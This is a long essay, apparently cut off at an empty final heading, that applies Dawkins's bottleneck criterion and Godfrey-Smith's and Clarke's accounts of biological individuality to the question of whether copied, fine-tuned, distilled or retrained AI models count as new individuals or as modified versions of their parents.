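# Bottlenecks and fresh starts as the line between a new AI model and a modified one

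## How models are made, copied and changed

Reproduction and growth both produce new living material, and it can be hard to tell which has happened. A strawberry plant that sends out a runner may have produced offspring or just grown larger. One way to decide is to look at the life cycle. If it narrows to a small stage, such as a single cell, and the organism builds up again from there, the result is a new individual. The same question arises for AI models. Developers copy them, train the copies further, use old models to teach new ones, and reuse training data from one project in the next. They talk about parent and child models, but these terms don't show which models are new and which are altered versions of old ones. The biological test suggests drawing the line between models that developers rebuilt from nothing and models that they adjusted.

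### From random numbers to a working model

A neural network is a long calculation. Its designers fix its overall form, the architecture, in advance. The weights are the learned numbers that fill the calculation in, and together with the architecture they determine what the model does. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, saves weights as a table that pairs each layer with its block of numbers. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) prints the outline of such a table for a small classifier. The table has ten entries, with 62,006 numbers in total. A large language model has the same kind of table with billions of numbers.

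Random initialisation sets a model's weights to random values before training, so that they contain nothing learned. For the language-model architectures in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), the standard software draws most of the values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, which puts about 95 per cent of them between −0.04 and 0.04. A few kinds of parameter start at exactly 0 or 1. The designers still choose the number of layers and their sizes, and a successor may well share these with an older model.

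Pre-training turns the random initial weights into a general-purpose model. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The standard penalty, given in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026), is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.5 it is about 0.7. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average penalty. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports training SmolLM-135M, a small model with 135 million weights, from random initialisation on 2.69 billion tokens, or roughly twenty per weight.

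Fine-tuning is further training that starts from weights already trained. That starting point is the key part of the definition, and it appears in both a US government glossary entry, NIST's *fine-tuning*, and a paper, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026). The paper writes the operation as $\theta' = \mathrm{FT}(\theta, D, c)$, where training on a dataset $D$ with settings $c$ turns the old weights $\theta$ into new weights $\theta'$. According to *LLMs*, a page from an introductory Google course, engineers sometimes need only a few hundred or a few thousand examples. A model with ten billion weights still has ten billion afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning updates all of them, while variants that need less computing power update only a subset.

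Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Google's example is a large model that scores comments for toxicity but costs too much to run on live traffic. It labels a pile of comments offline, and those labels then train a model small enough for the job. A teacher can also supply more than a label. After "the cat sat on the", the text itself offers one right answer, whereas a teacher might put 60 per cent on "mat", 20 on "rug" and the rest elsewhere, and the student's training target is the whole spread. Lu and Liu keep the teacher frozen, so that its weights never change, and blend the two kinds of penalty:

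$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0 this is ordinary pre-training, and with $\alpha$ at 1 the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities. Lu and Liu found that learning only from the teacher generally worked less well than a blend, so a well-made student usually learns from ordinary text too. The student can also be larger than its teacher. In one of their runs, a teacher with 0.7 billion weights, trained on 30 billion tokens, improved the benchmark accuracy of a student with 1.7 billion weights by 1.3 per cent over the same student trained without it.

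The word "distillation" does not specify the student's starting weights, which is a serious gap when deciding whether the student is a new model or a modified one. *KDFP* (2026) reports that much earlier work made the student by removing some of the teacher's layers. The main alternative is a student that has already had its own pre-training. Neither begins distillation with random weights. Only distillation into a randomly initialised student rebuilds everything, so only this kind belongs with training from scratch, which is any training that starts from random initialisation, whatever the source of the data.

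### Four procedures

These are the four cases to judge. "Inherited data" in the last row means training data reused from an earlier model's development, or text that an earlier model generated.

| Procedure | What carries over | What training rebuilds | Does the old model still exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copying a weight file | Every weight, exactly | Nothing | Yes |
| 2. Fine-tuning a copy | Every weight, as a starting value | Nothing from zero; training shifts some or all of the weights | Yes, because only the copy changes |
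| 3. Distilling into a randomly initialised student | The teacher's outputs, usually alongside ordinary text | Every weight | Yes, because the teacher stays frozen |
| 4. Training from scratch on inherited data | The data | Every weight | Perhaps; training needs only the data |

Real projects combine several of them. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the making of a language model with 16 billion weights from beginning to end. Pre-training started from scratch, so the weights were new, but others had made much of what went into them. Pre-training ran through 7.1 trillion tokens of text from eight public collections, several of which the chip company NVIDIA had released. The program that cuts the text into tokens came from DeepSeek-V3, another developer's model.

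Everything after that point was fine-tuning, if the word covers all training that starts from trained weights, though engineers often reserve it for the short, late stages. The developers trained on about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, then on about 214 billion more so that the model could handle long documents. They then used worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet a stated requirement. Each stage started from the weights the previous one had produced. The model also inherited the better and worse answers, which two older models, one strong and one weak, had generated. The last step was a distillation with two teachers, but it counts as fine-tuning by this definition because it started from an existing model, to which it was meant to add a skill.

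### Copying and changing are separate acts

Liu and colleagues published six checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, one for each major stage. They chose to keep the earlier versions as they made new ones. That choice is often easy to miss because the word "fine-tuning" doesn't distinguish copying a model from changing it. A developer who copies the weights before training ends up with two models, while one who trains the only copy ends up with one changed model.

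Programmers commonly mistake naming a model for copying it. Suppose a programmer wants to keep the best version of a model that is still in training, and stores its current state under a new name. Inkawhich warns that in PyTorch the new name points to the same numbers. Further training therefore changes the "saved" version too, and the programmer ends up with one model under two names. To get a second set of numbers, the programmer has to use an explicit copy command or write the numbers to disk.

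Downloading a publicly shared model creates a copy and leaves the original in place. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and traced family trees through the labels that uploaders attach. One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of them derive directly from Granite 3.1 and coexist with it. Five are fine-tuned versions and thirteen are quantisations, which store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

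Training a model in place, by contrast, looks like development, meaning change within the life of one individual. Most disputes concern models that somebody copies and then changes. The rival views also differ on whether the copy is already a new individual before anyone alters its weights.

### What counts as reproduction

The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith offers a starting definition in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Reproduction involves the production of a new individual, mainly through the causal role of specific earlier individuals, and the new individual is of the same kind as they are, broadly understood. A tree that puts out a branch has grown rather than reproduced, because the branch is not a new individual. A beaver's dam is not its offspring, because a dam is not the same kind of thing as a beaver. Something new that has no definite parents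 was not produced by reproduction. Godfrey-Smith calls the definition shallow but reasonable, expects every part of it to raise problems, and notes that it could apply to things that are not biological.

Some parts of the definition are harder to apply to AI models than others. "Of the same kind" is easy enough when one language model gives rise to another. "Specific earlier individuals" is awkward for training from scratch on inherited data, because a model that learned from eight collections has no obvious single parent, and perhaps no parents in the relevant sense. Fine-tuning and retraining may differ in whether they produce a "new individual", which is also the part biologists have found hardest. Quaking aspens can look like hundreds or thousands of separate trees scattered over many acres while all growing from one connected root system. Botanists have argued for decades over whether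 such stems are offspring or, in effect, branches.

The question matters because evolutionary theory depends on the answer. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and these differences are heritable, so that successful parents tend to have successful offspring. The conditions don't require genes. A population could inherit traits through culture and still evolve, and Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. Heredity in this sense can be quite weak. In Lewontin's later wording, which Godfrey-Smith quotes in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

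Fine-tuned copies seem to meet that standard. Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees of models by repeated fine-tuning, then tried to identify each model's parent using only the probabilities that the models assigned to sample texts. When the samples came from the fine-tuning data, their method picked the right parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent at best for guessing. A fine-tuned model evidently keeps traces of its parent's training. However, the method needed to know in advance which tasks the fine-tuning had covered, which made the test easier.

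Fitness is harder because it depends on what counts as one offspring. In the simplest sense, an individual's fitness is the number of offspring it has. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) already applies a version of this measure, the mean number of viable offspring, to language models. The IBM model has had eighteen offspring if every direct derivative counts, and five if lowering a model's precision is too small a change to make a new individual. If only models rebuilt from random weights count, it has had none in that tree, but the tree does not track retraining.

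Such choices can reverse the predicted direction of evolution. The simplest model of selection in *Evolution and Natural Selection* has two types, A and B, which copy themselves exactly and die after reproducing. If a fraction $p$ of the population is A, and the types leave $W_A$ and $W_B$ offspring on average, then the fraction in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{pW_A}{pW_A + (1-p)W_B}$$

Suppose each A-type model leaves five fine-tuned copies and one retrained successor, each B-type model leaves one fine-tuned copy and three retrained successors, and the population starts evenly split. If we count both copies and successors as offspring, A has six to B's four, and its share rises to 60 per cent. If we count only retrained successors, the same events give A one offspring to B's three, and its share falls to 25 per cent.

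Using the number of offspring to measure fitness also requires that a parent be able to have more than one. Another chapter by Godfrey-Smith, *Individuals*, illustrates this with metamorphosis. Many animals lose most of their cells in the change from larva to adult, but one larva yields at most one adult. If individuals are only replaced and never multiply, they can differ in fitness only if the population keeps shrinking. Fine-tuning a model in place is also replacement without multiplication, with one model before and one after. All four procedures in the table allow multiplication, since each can be run many times from the same source.

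The remaining question is how to tell a new individual from more of the old one. The same chapter describes one way, which is to look for a bottleneck. It credits this idea to the biologists John Tyler Bonner and Richard Dawkins, and Dawkins made the best-known argument for it. In its strict form, the bottleneck criterion counts a cycle as reproduction only if it meets two conditions. The cycle must go through a bottleneck, a stage at which little passes from parent to successor, and it must make a fresh start, rebuilding the successor from a state that does not contain the parent's finished structure. "Little" can mean few founding units, such as a single cell, or little information.

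## The case for requiring a bottleneck

Richard Dawkins made the argument for the bottleneck in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), in a chapter titled "Rediscovering the Organism", and retold it for general readers in the last chapter of the second edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1989). Dawkins is best known for the view that natural selection works on genes, which makes bodies puzzling, because genes could spread just as well through shapeless masses of cells that grew, broke up and grew again. Most animals instead have separate bodies built to a standard design, and nearly all of those bodies begin as a single cell. Dawkins thought that this bottleneck helped to explain the design.

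The later version of the argument compares two imaginary seaweeds that differ only in the size of the piece that leaves the parent. Splurge-weed grows in straggling branches, and pieces large or small sometimes break off from anywhere on the plant, drift away and keep growing elsewhere. Bottle-wrack straggles in the same way, but it releases single-celled spores, each of which grows into a new plant. Neither species reproduces sexually, so a spore has the same genes as its parent apart from new mutations.

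Splurge-weed has no clear line between growing and reproducing, because a broken-off branch behaves much as it would have if it had stayed attached. Bottle-wrack has to build each new plant from one cell, and Dawkins tied reproduction to that fresh start. In his account, the fresh start allows redesign, gives development a timetable, and leaves the plant's cells with a common interest.

### Redesign

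A splurge-weed fragment starts with its parent's branches already in place, so evolution can alter only what the fragment grows next, around that existing tissue. Bottle-wrack grows every part afresh in each generation, so a mutation that acts in the first few cell divisions can change the layout of the whole plant. Dawkins compared this with developing the jet engine. Engineers couldn't make one by hammering a propeller engine into a new shape. They had to start a new design, in which they could keep many ideas from the old engine but none of its actual parts.

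A computer program Dawkins wrote to accompany another book, *The Blind Watchmaker*, shows the effect on a small scale. As Dawkins recalls in the interview *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* (2015), the program put a branching figure in the middle of the screen with fourteen offspring around it. Nine numbers, which Dawkins called genes, fixed the shape of each figure. Mutation slightly raised or lowered a number, and the program drew each offspring from its own numbers. The user chose one to breed from, and after many rounds the figures could look like insects or flowers. A later version had sixteen genes, including some that repeated a section along the body, as in a centipede. Dawkins thinks the first segmented animal arose in a similar way. The machinery for building one segment already existed, so a single large mutation could have produced two.

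Dawkins used the program to make a different point, about why some lineages evolve more readily than others. It also illustrates redesign, because the program never edits the parent's picture. It can add a second body segment by changing one number, whereas someone editing the finished drawing would need a long series of coordinated changes, and most of the drawings along the way would be a mess.

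The redesign argument is about what is easy, and it includes no measure of how much an existing structure can change before starting again becomes the better option.

### A timetable

A cycle that always starts from one cell also has a fixed point from which to time events. Bottle-wrack's genes can switch on at set stages, some in the young plant and others only when it is ready to make spores. A mutation can then make a part appear earlier or later, and the change will recur at the same stage in every descendant that inherits it. Splurge-weed fragments don't start at a common stage. One may be a thumbnail-sized piece of new growth and another a metre of old branch, so no mutation could make a part appear at a set time, such as the third week. Dawkins regarded a regular cycle as a precondition for complicated embryos.

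### Cells with a common interest

A cell may mutate each time it divides. As a splurge-weed plant grows, its branches collect different mutations, and a large fragment that grows into the next plant carries a mixture of them. The new plant's cells may have last shared an ancestor many generations of plants earlier. But all the cells in a bottle-wrack plant descend from one recent spore, so they are genetically almost identical.

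Some simple arithmetic shows why the difference matters to natural selection. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a plant's cells have a certain mutation, and that each offspring starts from $n$ cells drawn at random. The total variation among the founding cells is $p(1-p)$, and on average it divides into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{between offspring}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}_{\text{within offspring}}$$

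If $n$ is 1, all the variation lies between offspring. When a tenth of the parent's cells are mutated, about one new plant in ten consists entirely of mutants and the rest have none. If $n$ is 100, only a hundredth of the variation lies between offspring, and nearly every new plant is about a tenth mutant. Selection then has little variation to act on between plants but plenty among the cells within each plant, so a mutation that makes a cell multiply faster can spread even if it harms the plant. Real fragments would be less mixed, since neighbouring cells tend to be close relatives, but the effect would be in the same direction.

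In a 2015 interview, Dawkins argues that what helps one gene in an animal's body reach the next generation usually helps the others, because they can get there only through its sperm or eggs. A virus in the same body can leave in a sneeze, and it may spread best by making the animal ill. Dawkins even defines an organism by the single route through which its genes leave.

All three effects concern the kinds of life cycle that can produce complex organisms, whereas the bottleneck criterion is about what counts as reproduction. Rainey and Kerr (2010), in *Cheats as first propagules*, supply much of the link a defender needs between the two. They describe groups of cells that survive for different lengths of time but never give rise to new groups. Selection can favour the longer-lived groups, but whatever helped them survive is lost when they die out. Improvements can build up at the level of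 the group only if groups produce groups. Rainey and Kerr doubt that accidental breakage would do this effectively, and they cite Dawkins's similar conclusion about "slapdash fissioning". A defender can then argue that reproduction matters to evolutionary theory because it lets selection shape whole organisms, and that only a cycle with a bottleneck lets selection do so, which biologists can test. If both claims are true, it is reasonable to reserve the word "reproduction" for such cycles.

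### Mixed and unmixed amoebae

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* is a useful test case because it forms a body by gathering cells. The amoebae live separately in soil and eat bacteria. When food runs short, about 10,000 of them collect into a slug a few millimetres long, which crawls towards heat and light. The front fifth of the cells die to form a stalk, and the rest climb it and turn into spores. Biologists call a strain a cheater if it gets more than its share of cells into the spores and leaves other strains to make the stalk.

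*Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, an account from Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment in which Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and a colleague kept the founding groups large. They began with one cell and let its descendants form fruiting bodies, which are stalks topped with spores. They then spread about a million spores on a new plate and repeated this for 30 rounds in 24 separate lines, so a new cheater always had cooperative neighbours to exploit. When they mixed the evolved amoebae with their ancestors at the end, 18 of the 24 lines showed significant evidence of cheating, according to slides by Strassmann. Grown alone, about a third of the individual clones from the evolved lines could no longer make a fruiting body. The team had never found such a strain among more than 2,000 clones from the wild.

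In another experiment the team took 90 lines through repeated single-cell bottlenecks, picking one amoeba at random each time. After almost a thousand generations, none had lost the ability to form fruiting bodies. The two experiments don't directly compare wide and narrow bottlenecks, because the amoebae in the 90 lines never had the chance to form fruiting bodies during the experiment, so cheaters could not have gained an advantage. The result did give an upper limit on how often mutation produces cheaters that cannot fruit alone. Using that limit in a population-genetic calculation, the team found that the descendants of one cell could divide for 100 generations or more before such cheaters became a problem. A hundred doublings would give about $10^{30}$ cells, far more than any animal has.

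*Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity* reports a later experiment that made the comparison more directly by manipulating the growth and dispersal of amoeba clones. Cheaters spread when relatedness within groups was low, and high relatedness was enough to stop them.

These results support Dawkins on the common interest of cells, but the protection comes from relatedness, and a single-cell stage is only one way to make cells closely related. Wild *Dictyostelium* builds each body from thousands of cells, and cooperation survives because those cells are usually close kin or clones. A large founding group can therefore have very little genetic variety.

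### How narrow the stage has to be

*The effect of bottleneck size on evolution in nested Darwinian populations* (Nitschke, Black and colleagues, 2023) uses a computer simulation to vary the number of founders directly. The simulation has 100 patches, each with a limited supply of food. A few cells settle in each patch and multiply, and their waste gradually kills them. Mutations make some cells grow slightly faster or slower than their parents. After a fixed time, the surviving cells disperse to fresh patches. Larger patches are more likely to supply founders, and all the founders of a new patch come from the same old one.

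With a long wait before dispersal, the interests of cells and patches conflict. Inside a patch, fast-growing cells outnumber slow ones. But a patch full of fast growers uses up its food early and has shrunk by the time of dispersal, so patches of slower cells leave more offspring. Nitschke and colleagues separate the two effects on the average growth rate $\beta$:

$$\text{change in } \beta \text{ per generation} = E[\Delta_w] + E[\Delta_b]$$

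Here $\Delta_w$ is the relative change, usually positive, while cells compete within a patch, and $\Delta_b$ is the relative change, usually negative, between a parent patch at dispersal and the new patch it founds. $E$ is the average over all patches. If the sum is negative, selection between patches outweighs selection within them.

| Cells that found each patch | What happens to the growth rate (100 patches) |
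|---|---|
| 1 | Falls from 3.0 to about 1.5, close to the rate that makes patches largest |
| 2 to 5 | Still falls, but more slowly |
| 15 | The two effects almost cancel |
| 20 | Rises without limit, because competition within patches wins |
| 20 in most patches, 1 in about five patches out of 100 | Falls again |

The surprising result in the last row arises because a patch that starts from one cell has no competition at first, and its uniformity lasts for several generations even if later founding groups are large. When Nitschke and colleagues simulated 500 patches instead of 100, they saw no reversal at any size they tried, because chance had less influence on which patches left offspring. The switch between 15 and 20 cells is therefore specific to one set of conditions. When dispersal came early, fast growth benefited both the cells and the patch, and the bottleneck hardly mattered.

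So the simulation supports Dawkins's view of what a bottleneck does but weakens the case for requiring a strict one in every cycle. Nitschke and colleagues conclude that evolution towards multicellular life could begin with only occasional narrow stages. They suggest that single-cell stages may be so common in nature because narrow bottlenecks speed up evolution at the level of the group, and because more complicated development would benefit from them. Their model doesn't include development, so it cannot test the second explanation.

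### Mats that had to rebuild themselves

Development did appear in an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In an undisturbed glass tube, some cells mutate and start producing a glue that holds daughter cells together. The cells form a mat on the surface of the liquid, where there is plenty of oxygen. Some soon mutate again and stop making glue, but stay in the mat and share the oxygen. As these cheaters multiply, the mat weakens and eventually sinks. Rainey and Kerr had proposed that the cheaters might also be a way for the mat to reproduce, since they can swim off and later mutate back into glue-makers.

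Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) tested this under two regimes in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*. In the two-phase regime, they let a mat grow for six days, kept only its cheaters, and gave the cheaters three days to produce glue-makers again. One colony of glue-makers then founded the next mat. In the comparison regime, they picked glue-makers at both steps. Every new mat in either regime therefore came through a single-cell bottleneck. In a first trial of the two-phase regime, all 120 lines died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats had not produced cheaters in time. For the main experiment, they divided 120 lines per regime into 15 populations of eight and replaced each line that failed with a copy of a surviving line from the same population.

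After ten generations, lines in both regimes had become better at leaving new mats. In the comparison regime, the number of cells per mat had also risen, and this improvement in the cells was enough to explain the improvement in the lines. In the two-phase regime, the number of cells had fallen, but the lines had improved by switching between glue-makers and cheaters earlier and more reliably. When the researchers doubled the length of each phase, the production of cheaters still peaked on day six, when the mats had previously needed them. In the most successful line, a mutation had made a short stretch of DNA in a glue-controlling gene prone to expand and contract, which turned the glue off and on. This looks very much like the beginnings of Dawkins's timetable, though the bacteria had to follow a schedule set by experimenters.

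Hammerschmidt and colleagues say that the fitness of the lines became decoupled from the fitness of their cells. Nitschke and colleagues, who include one member of the earlier team, report that this interpretation is now disputed. If researchers measure both kinds of fitness over the same events, including the founding of new mats, the two are always equal. The regimes differ however the dispute is settled, because the same measurements gave opposite results for cells under the two regimes.

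The result is mixed for the bottleneck criterion. Mats in the comparison regime also passed through one cell and grew up again, yet they showed no sign of evolving a developmental programme, and their ability to switch declined. A regular bottleneck was therefore not enough to produce such a programme. This is compatible with the criterion, which sets only necessary conditions. But the experiment could not show that a bottleneck is necessary, because both regimes had one.

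A follow-up study, *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, kept the full life cycle in both treatments and varied whether cells from different lines mixed while dispersing. Mixing favoured fast cell growth over traits that helped the group. Even with a well-organised life cycle, groups have less chance to evolve if outsiders can join at the bottleneck.

### Applying the argument to AI models

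Dawkins and these experimenters were writing about organisms, so extending their case to AI models means turning each of Dawkins's reasons into a question about how developers make a successor.

The defender's case looks strongest on redesign, that is, on whether the successor can have a structure that its developers could not easily have reached by adjusting its parent. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the parent's architecture, whereas someone who trains a student from random initialisation can choose a different number of layers or a different size, as Lu and Liu did with a student larger than its teacher. The jet engine comparison fits distillation well because the student learns from what the teacher does, and its developers discard the teacher's weights. Experiments on models would have to show how much freedom this gives in practice, since a fine-tuned model might change a great deal and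 a retrained one might turn out much like its predecessor.

A timetable requires each successor to go through its stages from a common starting point. Training from random initialisation provides one, and a developer can repeat the same sequence for the next model. The defender can also treat the later training of a model like Instella-MoE, including its long-document training and reinforcement learning, as stages in the development of one individual, much as adolescence is a stage in a person's life. Fine-tuning someone else's finished model has no such place in the sequence, and in a long chain of fine-tuned models each model starts wherever the last one stopped. But if a hundred companies fine-tuned the same released model with the same recipe, they would all share a starting point and a fixed schedule. The timetable argument therefore counts more against long chains of modification than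 against fine-tuning itself.

The argument from common interest is even less useful for distinguishing the procedures. It requires that everything in the successor came by one route, so that no part could spread at the expense of the others. A copied weight file easily meets that standard, because all the weights are copied together. If a single route is enough to make something an organism, the file qualifies as much as an egg does. The argument also assumes parts that can multiply at different rates, and it is unclear whether models have any.

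The defender's verdict on the four procedures therefore rests mainly on redesign:

| Procedure | Do the parent's weights pass to the successor? | Is there a fresh start? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a weight file | All of them | No | More of the old model |
| Fine-tuning a copy | All of them, as starting values | No | The old model, modified |
| Distilling into a randomly initialised student | None | Yes | Passes; can be a new individual |
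| Training from scratch on inherited data | None | Yes | Passes; can be a new individual |

The table measures a bottleneck's narrowness by counting weights, the closest thing a model has to founding cells. Measuring information instead could give a different result, since a teacher's outputs or an inherited dataset may contain a lot of it. The two passes are also provisional, because a model trained from scratch may still lack a definite parent and so not be offspring. The defender can firmly conclude only that fine-tuning a copy does not produce a new individual.

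A defender of the bottleneck requirement can use Dawkins's distinction between replicators and vehicles to answer the objection that copying a file turns one thing into two. Replicators, such as genes, get copied. They build vehicles, such as bodies, which are built anew in each generation rather than copied. On this view, a developer who duplicates a weight file has replicated the weights without building a new body, just as a cell dividing in a growing body replicates its DNA without building a new body.

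The drawback of this reply is that all 146 derivatives in the Granite 3.1 family would be parts or versions of a single individual, even though different people own them, train them for different jobs and can delete one without affecting the rest. A defender can cite aspen groves as a precedent. Godfrey-Smith, however, uses aspens and other awkward cases to argue for a "permissive" view of reproduction that admits many ways of producing new living things from old ones.

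## The case for counting modified copies as offspring

The permissive view starts from what natural selection requires. Suppose a strawberry plant spreads by runners, and the new plants differ slightly, including in how many runners they put out. If each plant passes its traits on to the plants it produces, traits that go with more runners will become more common. The population will then have evolved by natural selection, even though no plant had to grow from a single cell. Godfrey-Smith argues that even if spreading by runners is only a reproduction-like process, that is enough for natural selection.

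Fine-tuned models can fit the same description. Suppose fifty developers fine-tune copies of one released model. The copies differ, and later developers build on some more than others. The parent-finding test by Ogawa and colleagues suggests that the next round of copies keeps traces of its parents. Whatever made some copies popular can then spread to later ones.

A defender of the bottleneck can still call all these copies one individual, much as some botanists treat genetically identical plants as parts of one scattered plant. Godfrey-Smith rejects the botanists' principle. If a new individual had to differ genetically from its parent, identical twins would be two parts of one person, and a bacterium that split without mutating would only have grown, not reproduced, yet bacteria plainly evolve. Reproduction concerns particular things rather than types, so two perfect duplicates are still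 two individuals. On this view, an exact copy of a weight file is a second model even before anyone changes a weight.

That argument refutes a demand for genetic novelty, but it doesn't refute the bottleneck criterion, because every bacterium begins as one cell. To reject the criterion, a critic has to explain why a bottleneck should be optional when Dawkins tied it to redesign, timing and cooperation among cells.

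### A matter of degree

Godfrey-Smith keeps the bottleneck but makes it one of three features that reproducing things have to varying degrees. The first, $B$, is how far the life cycle narrows between generations. The second, $G$, is reproductive specialisation, which is high when only certain parts can produce offspring, as with eggs and sperm. The third, $I$, is integration, how far the parts work together. Humans rank high on all three. Oaks and *Volvox*, a green alga that lives in balls of cells, are closer to us on these scales than aspens or herds of buffalo.

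In a review of the book, the philosopher Kim Sterelny pointed out that under this approach biologists don't have to decide whether a wolf pack passes a threshold for reproducing. They can ask instead how much evolution a population of packs could support. Sterelny also stressed Godfrey-Smith's distinction between minimal Darwinian populations, which can change by selection, and paradigm ones, which can produce complex new adaptations. The cells of a worker ant form a Darwinian population because they vary, divide and pass on their mutations, but selection among them can produce very little.

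The four procedures for making models differ on only one of the three scales, the bottleneck. Integration is high for all four, because a network's weights are useful only in combination. Reproductive specialisation is low for all four, because developers copy or train the whole model, and no part of it specialises in producing successors. If we measure the bottleneck in weights, copying and fine-tuning score close to zero, and the two procedures that start from random weights score high.

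The scores for specialisation and integration are rather forced. A company may keep one master copy of a model, make every later version from it, and run thousands of other copies that never have descendants. If the individual is the whole fleet, the master copy resembles a germ line, the cells that an animal sets aside for reproduction, and the specialisation score, $G$, is high after all. Integration is hard to score because the three scales apply only to collectives, whose parts can themselves reproduce, as Clarke notes in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (2013). High integration matters in an animal because it restrains cells that might otherwise reproduce independently. A model's individual weights can't reproduce, so they don't need this restraint.

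Models fit better into another of Godfrey-Smith's categories, scaffolded reproducers such as viruses and chromosomes, which multiply only with the help of machinery outside themselves. A weight file is an extreme case, since it needs a computer to copy it and usually a person to decide that the copy is worth making. A low bottleneck score is only weak evidence against counting modified copies as offspring, because the scales were meant for a different kind of reproducer.

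Some philosophers think that even a sliding scale gives the bottleneck too much weight. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2013) discuss biofilms, which are communities of bacteria that interact closely and transfer DNA among themselves. They consider biofilms good candidates for biological individuals because biofilms have repeatable life cycles and interact with the environment in ways that affect the whole community together. But biofilms have no reproductive bottleneck and fare badly on Godfrey-Smith's account, which Ereshefsky and Pedroso therefore call too restrictive. The example will persuade only readers who already think that a biofilm is an individual, since a defender of the bottleneck can conclude instead that it is a group of separate organisms.

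### Other ways to do a bottleneck's work

Clarke starts from how biologists use the concept of an individual. They count individuals to measure fitness, and they measure fitness to predict which traits will spread. The literature has at least fifteen definitions of the individual, and they don't all pick out the same things.

Female aphids, for example, spend the summer producing daughters without sex, then reproduce sexually once at the end of the season. Under one definition, only what grows from a fertilised egg is a new individual, so all the daughters of a summer are parts of a single individual. Under the bottleneck definition, each insect is an individual because it grew from one cell. Suppose every insect in such a clone starts the summer with version A1 of a gene. A mutant version, A2, appears and helps its carriers have more daughters, and by the end of the summer 80 per cent of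 the insects carry it. A biologist who counts whole clones will expect next year's clones to carry mostly A1. The prediction fails because selection took place among insects that the biologist didn't count separately.

The bottleneck definition gives the better count here, but for AI models it could lead to the same mistake the clone-counter makes. Someone who treats the whole Granite 3.1 family as one individual will miss any selection among its 146 derivatives. For example, if developers keep building on the derivatives that are good at coding, the family will change while the number of individuals stays at one.

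Clarke proposes defining individuals by the function that bottlenecks serve, which is to limit selection inside the body, as in Dawkins's argument about cells with a common interest. Other mechanisms have the same effect. A damaged cell may destroy itself, the immune system kills mutants, and honeybee workers police one another's reproduction. A germ line prevents a mutation in a skin cell from reaching the next generation. Clarke calls all of these policing mechanisms and sees no reason to insist on any particular one, just as insects, molluscs and owls all count as having eyes though the structures are very different.

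A bottleneck alone doesn't make all the cells in a body genetically identical, either. Godfrey-Smith estimates that a human cell picks up about 1.8 single-letter DNA changes each time it divides. Two cells in the same body whose last common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago would therefore differ in about 144 places, even though the whole body grew from one egg.

An individual needs more than policing. The parts of a muscle cell cooperate well, but nobody studying human evolution counts muscle cells, because the body has suppressed their ability to compete independently. Clarke therefore adds demarcation mechanisms, which increase or maintain the capacity for selection between individuals. Skins and cell walls can do this by keeping groups from mixing, and sex can do it by making offspring differ. An individual must have both policing and demarcation mechanisms, though it can have them to varying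 degrees.

A fine-tuned copy does well by this standard. No weight can multiply at the expense of the others, so there is almost no internal competition to suppress. Dawkins's objection to plants that spread by many-celled pieces is that their mixed cell lines compete, so it does not apply to models. Separate storage and owners also keep copies distinct, so one can spread while another disappears, and fine-tuning gives them differences to pass on. The case for counting an unmodified duplicate as offspring is weaker, because it has no differences yet for selection to act on.

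This stretches the account somewhat. Clarke defines policing for things made of living parts, and says little about the simplest organisms beyond requiring that they vary in heritable ways that affect their success. Still, a randomly initialised student would qualify on the same grounds as a fine-tuned copy, so its fresh start would not strengthen its case.

If bottlenecks were the main route to complex bodies, organisms with strict bottlenecks should be more complex than others. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* tested this by comparing organisms across several independent origins of multicellular life. Organisms with a strict single-cell bottleneck had no more cells or cell types than organisms that reproduce by splitting into pieces (fission). Organisms that set aside a germ line early did have more cell types, though not more cells.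 This is some evidence against Dawkins's argument, but cell counts are a crude measure of good design. Strict bottlenecks and early germ lines also tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate.

Ryan's *The Evolution of Biological Individuality by Social Niche Construction* (2016) offers the defender more support. In Ryan's theory, a bottleneck aligns the interests of the cells in a group and, as a side effect, moves selection up from the cells to the group. This agrees with Dawkins about why bottlenecks matter and is compatible with Clarke's view that a bottleneck is one of several causes of this shift.

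### Parts of the parent

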